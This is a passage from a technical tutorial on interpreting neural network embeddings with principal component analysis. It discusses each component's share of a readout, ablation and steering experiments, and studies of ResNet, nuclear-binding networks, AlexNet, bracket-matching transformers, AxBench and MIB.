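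Dai and colleagues had the great advantage of knowing what to look for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for locating known variables inside language models of up to 8 billion weights, on tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A supervised method, which learns its directions from examples of the variable, did best. Sparse autoencoder units, which like principal components come from the embeddings alone, did no better than the embedding's original coordinates. A supervised search can find a hard feature with little variance, but only if someone has thought to look for that feature.

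## Tests that remove or change components

PCA doesn't take the readout into account, so correlations between components and input variables can't show whether the model uses a component. An analyst can find out by removing or changing the component in the embedding and observing what happens to the output. If the readout is a weighted sum, the analyst can calculate the effect from the weights without running an experiment.

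### Each component's share of the output

Suppose the output score is $w^\top h$, plus any constant. Every embedding equals the average embedding plus its scores multiplied by the component directions, so

$$w^\top h_i - w^\top \bar h = \sum_k (w^\top a_k)\, z_{ik}.$$

Each term is the amount by which component $k$ raises or lowers the output for input $i$. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, and the scores on component $k$ have variance $\lambda_k$, so the variances of these terms add up:

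$$\text{variance of the output} = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(w^\top a_k)^2 .$$

If an embedding has two components with eigenvalues 9 and 1, and a readout gives them weights of 0.1 and 1, the first component has 90% of the embedding's variance but accounts for only about 8% of the output's variance. The first contributes $9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.09$ to the output's variance and the second contributes $1 \times 1^2 = 1$, so the first component's share is $0.09/1.09$.

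A component's share of the output variance equals the square of its correlation with the output score, so adding a row for the predicted log-odds to the Dutch table would have given this share directly.

Rescaling the coordinates affects a component's share of the output's variance less than its share of the embedding's variance. In the earlier example, where the output was $h_1 + h_2$ and the variances were 9 and 1, dividing $h_1$ by nine made $h_2$ the first component. The readout weight on $h_1$ grew ninefold to compensate, so $h_1$ still accounted for 90% of the output's variance. Maps that mix the coordinates change the shares of the output's variance because they change the components.

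The calculation works for any model with a logistic readout, including the Dutch network, as long as the output score is the log-odds. Probabilities are a nonlinear function of the log-odds, so contributions to them aren't additive. If the analyst standardised the embedding, they must first multiply each readout weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. A classifier with several classes has a separate set of shares for each comparison between two classes, where $w$ is the difference between their weights.

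The published Dutch figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose the predicted probabilities are correct on average for children with any given embedding. Then

$$r(z_1, \text{completion}) = r(z_1, \text{predicted probability}) \times r(\text{predicted probability}, \text{completion}).$$

The left side is 0.38, ignoring the sign. The network's yes-or-no predictions correlate with completion at 0.35, and its probabilities carry more information, so their correlation with completion is probably a little higher. If that correlation were 0.45, the first component would correlate with the predicted probability at 0.84 and account for 71% of its variance. If it were 0.40, the figures would be 0.95 and 90%. If so, the network's output depends mostly on the first component, as Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues concluded, but the component is nearly the prediction itself, and the label "parental background"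 would describe what correlates with the prediction.

### Keeping only the largest components

When several non-linear layers follow the embedding, the components' contributions to the output are no longer additive, so the analyst has to run an experiment. One option is to keep the first few components, discard the rest and measure how much accuracy remains.

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023), Harlev, Stinis and colleagues removed components from the activations of ResNet-18, a residual network that classified 92.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They standardised the activations after each of its eight blocks, kept only the first $d$ components, and trained three simple classifiers on the scores. The first looks up the ten most similar training images, the second picks the class with the nearest average, and the third,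 a support vector machine, separates the classes with flat boundaries.

From the fifth block onwards, all three classifiers matched the network's accuracy with ten components or fewer. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough for 90% of that accuracy, although they explained only 20–40% of the variance. Following the common rule of keeping 90% of the variance would have retained many components that the classifiers didn't need.

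Harlev and colleagues' explanation is neural collapse, in which the embeddings of all images in a class move towards their average. This fits the variance figures well, because ten equally spaced class averages occupy nine dimensions with the same variance in each, so two or three components would hold 22–33% of the total. But the nine eigenvalues would then be equal and the directions of the components arbitrary, so there would be no point in naming the components.

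Results differed in the earlier blocks, where the nearest-average classifier stopped improving at about 100 components and the similar-images classifier got worse beyond that point. The support vector machine kept improving until it had all the components, so the small components in these blocks contained useful information about the classes. Because the classifiers were new, the experiment shows what information the components contain, but not whether the network's own later layers use it in the same way.

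### A helix in a model of atomic nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, kept the network's own later layers. They trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from the number of protons, $Z$, and the number of neutrons, $N$. The network has a learned embedding for each value of $Z$ and of $N$. The most important property is the binding energy, the energy required to break a nucleus apart, for which physicists have an approximate formula:

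$$E_B = a_V A - a_S A^{2/3} - a_C\frac{Z^2-Z}{A^{1/3}} - a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A} + \delta(N,Z), \qquad A = N + Z.$$

The first term (volume) grows with the size of the nucleus. The fourth (asymmetry) lowers the energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ, and the last (pairing) depends on whether each number is odd or even.

Kitouni and colleagues set all but the first $k$ principal components of a layer's activations to zero, converted the result back to the original coordinates and ran the rest of the network on it. A fairly small number of components recovered most of the network's performance.

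In a plot of the first three components, the embeddings of successive proton or neutron numbers form a helix. Kitouni and colleagues fitted an ideal helix to the most helix-like stretch. Measured from a point on the helix's axis, with the third coordinate running along that axis, the embedding of number $t$ lies at about

$$(R\cos\theta_t,\; R\sin\theta_t,\; P t), \qquad \theta_t = \theta_0 + 2\pi f t .$$

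Here $R$ is the radius, $f$ the number of turns per step, $\theta_0$ the starting angle and $P$ the distance moved along the axis per step. The researchers then changed one parameter at a time and looked at the predictions. Lengthening the helix by 20% raised the predicted energy per particle by a roughly constant amount, as a larger volume term would. For a fixed number of neutrons, the energy per particle forms an arc as protons are added, peaking at the most stable nucleus. Increasing the radius by 50% made these arcs sharper and halving it made them flatter, effects the researchers connect with the asymmetry term. Doubling $f$ produced two arcs instead of one.

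This is much better evidence than a plot, because particular changes to the shape had particular effects on the output. The matches with the formula are weaker evidence, since Kitouni and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results. They also say it is not yet fully clear how the embeddings lead to the output.

A helix is smooth and wave-like, so it may be one of the artefacts PCA produces from any smooth sequence. Kitouni and colleagues argue that meaningless components would not have recovered most of the performance. This argument is weak, because the largest components of a smooth sequence reproduce the embedding closely, whatever gave it its shape. They also argue that such artefacts have one frequency per component, with slower waves explaining more variance, and that some patterns in their plots don't fit this description. In one network, even and odd proton numbers separate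 along the third component. Smoothness can't explain that, because it would place neighbouring numbers close together.

Comparisons between training tasks are stronger evidence that the helix depends on what the network learned. It appeared only when binding energy was among the quantities to predict. When the networks were trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the embeddings formed a continuous curve without the helix's turns, although accuracy on unseen nuclei was roughly similar. So the networks that have a helix use it, but a network can predict binding energies about as well without one.

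Kitouni and colleagues also named the components of the last hidden layer, where the readout is linear. They compared each component's scores across all nuclei with each term in the physicists' formulas, using cosine similarity, which is close to a correlation. The first component matched the volume term. The fifth had a staircase pattern resembling the correction for "magic numbers", at which nuclei are unusually stable, and the seventh matched the pairing term. An analyst who kept only the first three components would have missed the fifth and seventh.

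They then searched for simple formulas that reproduced the components. A binding-energy formula built from only the first and third components had a typical error of about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the standard formula on the same data. The new formula is harder to interpret, but it shows that a component can be useful even when it is hard to name what it represents.

### Components compared with single neurons

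An alternative to PCA is to explain a layer one neuron at a time. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In one layer, the first 42 principal components explain 80% of the variance, while it takes 2,782 individual neurons to explain as much. PCA was guaranteed to need no more directions than single neurons, because no other set of perpendicular directions can explain more variance than the same number of principal components. But the size of the gap means that the neurons in this layer vary together in a small number of patterns.

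In their second comparison, they removed components one at a time, starting with the largest, and measured how quickly AlexNet's accuracy fell. They then did the same with neurons, starting with those that varied most. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed components. The largest components therefore matter for AlexNet's accuracy, which is evidence in favour of PCA. But removing a component removes more variance than removing a neuron, so part of the difference may only reflect how much of the embedding was gone at each step. Comparing the two at equal amounts of removed variance would separate these effects.

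To test interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of image sequences. One sequence was ordered along a component or neuron, and the other contained the same images shuffled. Participants had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. This is a good test because it has a correct answer, unlike asking people for an interpretation. It shows that people can see a gradual change along a component, but not that they would describe the change correctly or agree on a name for it.

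### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar data

Keeping only a few components gives a simplified version of the model. If its predictions match the original's, the analyst may feel safe explaining the simplified version instead. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the match holds on inputs unlike those used to find the components.

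Researchers trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They scored predictions only for closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets. To get these right, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models seemed to do this in two steps, much like a human-written algorithm for the task. The first layer computed the nesting depth at each position, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket.

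The search in the second layer relies on attention. The model computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for each position it can attend to, then takes most of its information from positions where the query and key have a large dot product. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and applied singular value decomposition, which gives the principal components if the data are centred first. They then replaced every key and query with its projection onto the first few directions and ran the rest of the model as usual.

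The models were tested on several sets of 20,000 sequences. One set used patterns of opening and closing brackets from training, but with different bracket types. Others used new patterns, and the hardest used deeper nesting. The original models were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones and about 75% accurate on the more deeply nested sequences.

With only four dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still nearly always right. An analyst who tested only familiar patterns would have concluded that four dimensions explained the search, and would have predicted failures that didn't happen. Replacing keys and queries with the nearest of a few cluster averages led to the same problem.

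One of the largest components separates odd depths from even ones. At moderate depths, the mistakes of both the original model and a version with eight dimensions tended to be two levels too high or too low, as one would expect if the models relied on that component. At depths 11 and 12, the original often found the right bracket where the simplified model didn't. Whether the depth is odd or even is usually enough information in easy cases, but harder ones seem to require finer distinctions that lie in smaller components, which the simplified models lack.

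A simplification that doesn't depend on data can lead an analyst to overestimate the model rather than underestimate it. Friedman and colleagues also made the second layer take all its information from the position with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting.

The problem also appeared in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and found that the simplified model agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names than for spaces and keywords, which are easier to guess from nearby characters. In the worst case, cutting one head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on repeated names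 to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language. That head seemed to copy whatever had followed the same text earlier. There was no such gap for Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

Friedman and colleagues expect that including unfamiliar inputs when computing the components would help in some cases. But a feature that matters for hard inputs may still have little variance, as in the experiments with easy and hard features. Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified only one part at a time, and they suggest that simplifying a whole model might produce larger gaps.

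Three components might likewise reproduce the Dutch network's predictions for most children but not for those in unusual circumstances, such as children with no known father. Overall agreement would still be high because there are few such children, so the analyst would need to check them separately.

### Finding and steering concepts in language models

Researchers often look for a direction in a language model's embeddings that corresponds to a concept, such as a topic or a tone. They can detect the concept by measuring how far an embedding lies along the direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its embeddings while it generates text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that PCA does poorly at both. Their evidence comes largely from AxBench (Wu and Arora, 2025), a benchmark that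 compares many methods on the same concepts. PCA did worse than most of the other methods, including sparse autoencoders.

The way AxBench uses PCA probably explains part of this result. It computes the first component only from texts that contain the concept. Centring then subtracts the average of those texts, which removes what they all share. The first component is the direction in which texts about cooking, for example, differ most from one another, so there is little reason for it to separate them from texts about other things. The benchmark is therefore good evidence against this procedure, but weaker evidence about PCA on a mix of texts with and without the concept.

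The benchmark MIB is a fairer test of components because it lets a method choose any of them, whatever their variance. Mueller and colleagues start from a hypothesis about the steps of a task and test whether some part of the embedding holds an intermediate result. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the last digits. To test this, the researchers run the model on 17 + 25 and on 30 + 47, which has no carry. They then replace the part of the embedding thought to hold the carry in the first sum with the same part from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

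To choose the components, MIB learns which ones to swap by trying to make the model's answers match the hypothesis. It does the same for the embedding's original coordinates and for sparse autoencoder units. The supervised method is free to learn its own directions. These are the percentages of swaps that gave the expected answer in Llama 3.1, averaged over layers:

| What the researchers swapped | Position of the right answer (science questions) | Position of the right answer (simple multiple choice) | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
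|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with supervision | 74 | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected original coordinates | 69 | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 72 | 53 | 62 | 37 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder units | 55 | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| The whole embedding | 47 | 46 | 53 | 35 |

Principal components nearly matched the supervised directions on the science questions, but otherwise did worse than the original coordinates. Mueller and colleagues suspect that too little data hurt the components on the simple multiple-choice task, where they had only about 100 examples to compute them from. Averaging over layers also affects this comparison, since in the best layer for that task, components scored 74 and the original coordinates 73.

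The scores for the carry are low throughout. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may represent it non-linearly. Non-linear methods could be used to search for it, but *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on MIB, points out that such methods are flexible enough to find potentially any variable. Finding a carry this way would therefore be weak evidence that the model itself had computed one.

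Barez and colleagues attribute the general weakness of PCA to two of its assumptions. Much of the information researchers look for matters only in certain contexts, so it adds little to the variance over all texts. The directions that represent different concepts may also overlap, while principal components must be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues still describe PCA as fast and stable, and note that it can beat sparse autoencoders at locating known variables, as it did on the science questions.

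### What an intervention leaves open

Removing a component can create an embedding that no real input would produce. Suppose a network represents the months on a circle, with scores $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on two components. Setting the first score to its average, zero, leaves $(0, \sin\theta)$, which moves most months inside the circle and puts two of them at its centre. Training did not determine what the later layers should do with such points, so if the output becomes nonsense, that may be because the points are unusual rather than because the network was using the information in that component.

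Steering has a similar problem, because a large enough change moves any embedding out of its normal range. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions. The output of a linear readout shifts in proportion to the change in the embedding, so this problem arises only when non-linear layers follow.

Taking replacement values from another real input, as MIB does, keeps each score within its usual range. The combination of scores can still be unusual, such as when an analyst gives a child from a poor migrant family the first-component score of a child with rich Dutch parents. The choice of replacement can also affect the conclusion. Mueller and colleagues searched for the connections in a model that matter to a task by swapping in either values from other inputs or averages. The connections they found using values from other inputs did better in their tests, which they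 say is expected because the tests also used values from other inputs.

A component may also appear unimportant because another can do the same job. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the embedding holds $x$ and $x^2$. These are uncorrelated, so they are the two principal components, with 75% and 25% of the variance. The network must answer "yes" when $x$ is not zero. Its readout answers "yes" if the first score is more than 0.5 away from zero or if the second is above its average. If the analyst sets either component to its average, the network still answers correctly every time, because the other component is enough. If the analyst sets both to their averages, the answer is always "no". Testing one component at a time would therefore suggest that the network uses neither. Mueller and colleagues similarly note that measuring connections separately may not predict the effect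 of removing several together.

Finally, a large effect on the output doesn't show that a component has been named correctly. Suppose an embedding copies parental education and household income, which correlate at 0.8, and the readout uses only education. The first component is proportional to their sum and correlates with each at 0.95, so an analyst might call it "income". Its eigenvalue is 1.8 and the readout's weight on it is $1/\sqrt2$, so it contributes $1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ of an output variance of 1. Removing it would eliminate 90% of the variation in the output, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the network relies on income. The analyst could discover the mistake by raising a child's household income in the input while keeping the parents' education fixed, which would move the score on the first component but leave the prediction unchanged.

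Names are also open to confirmation bias because people notice the changes they already expect, as Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) warned in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, an earlier paper on naming components from images. To check the method, they built 28 edge-detecting filters whose edges differed in three known ways: spacing, angle and light–dark order. They could recognise spacing and light–dark order among the principal components but not angle, even when they kept six components. They could identify this omission only because they had built the filters themselves. ICA found all three properties. They suggest that PCA may have missed angle because its components have to be perpendicular.
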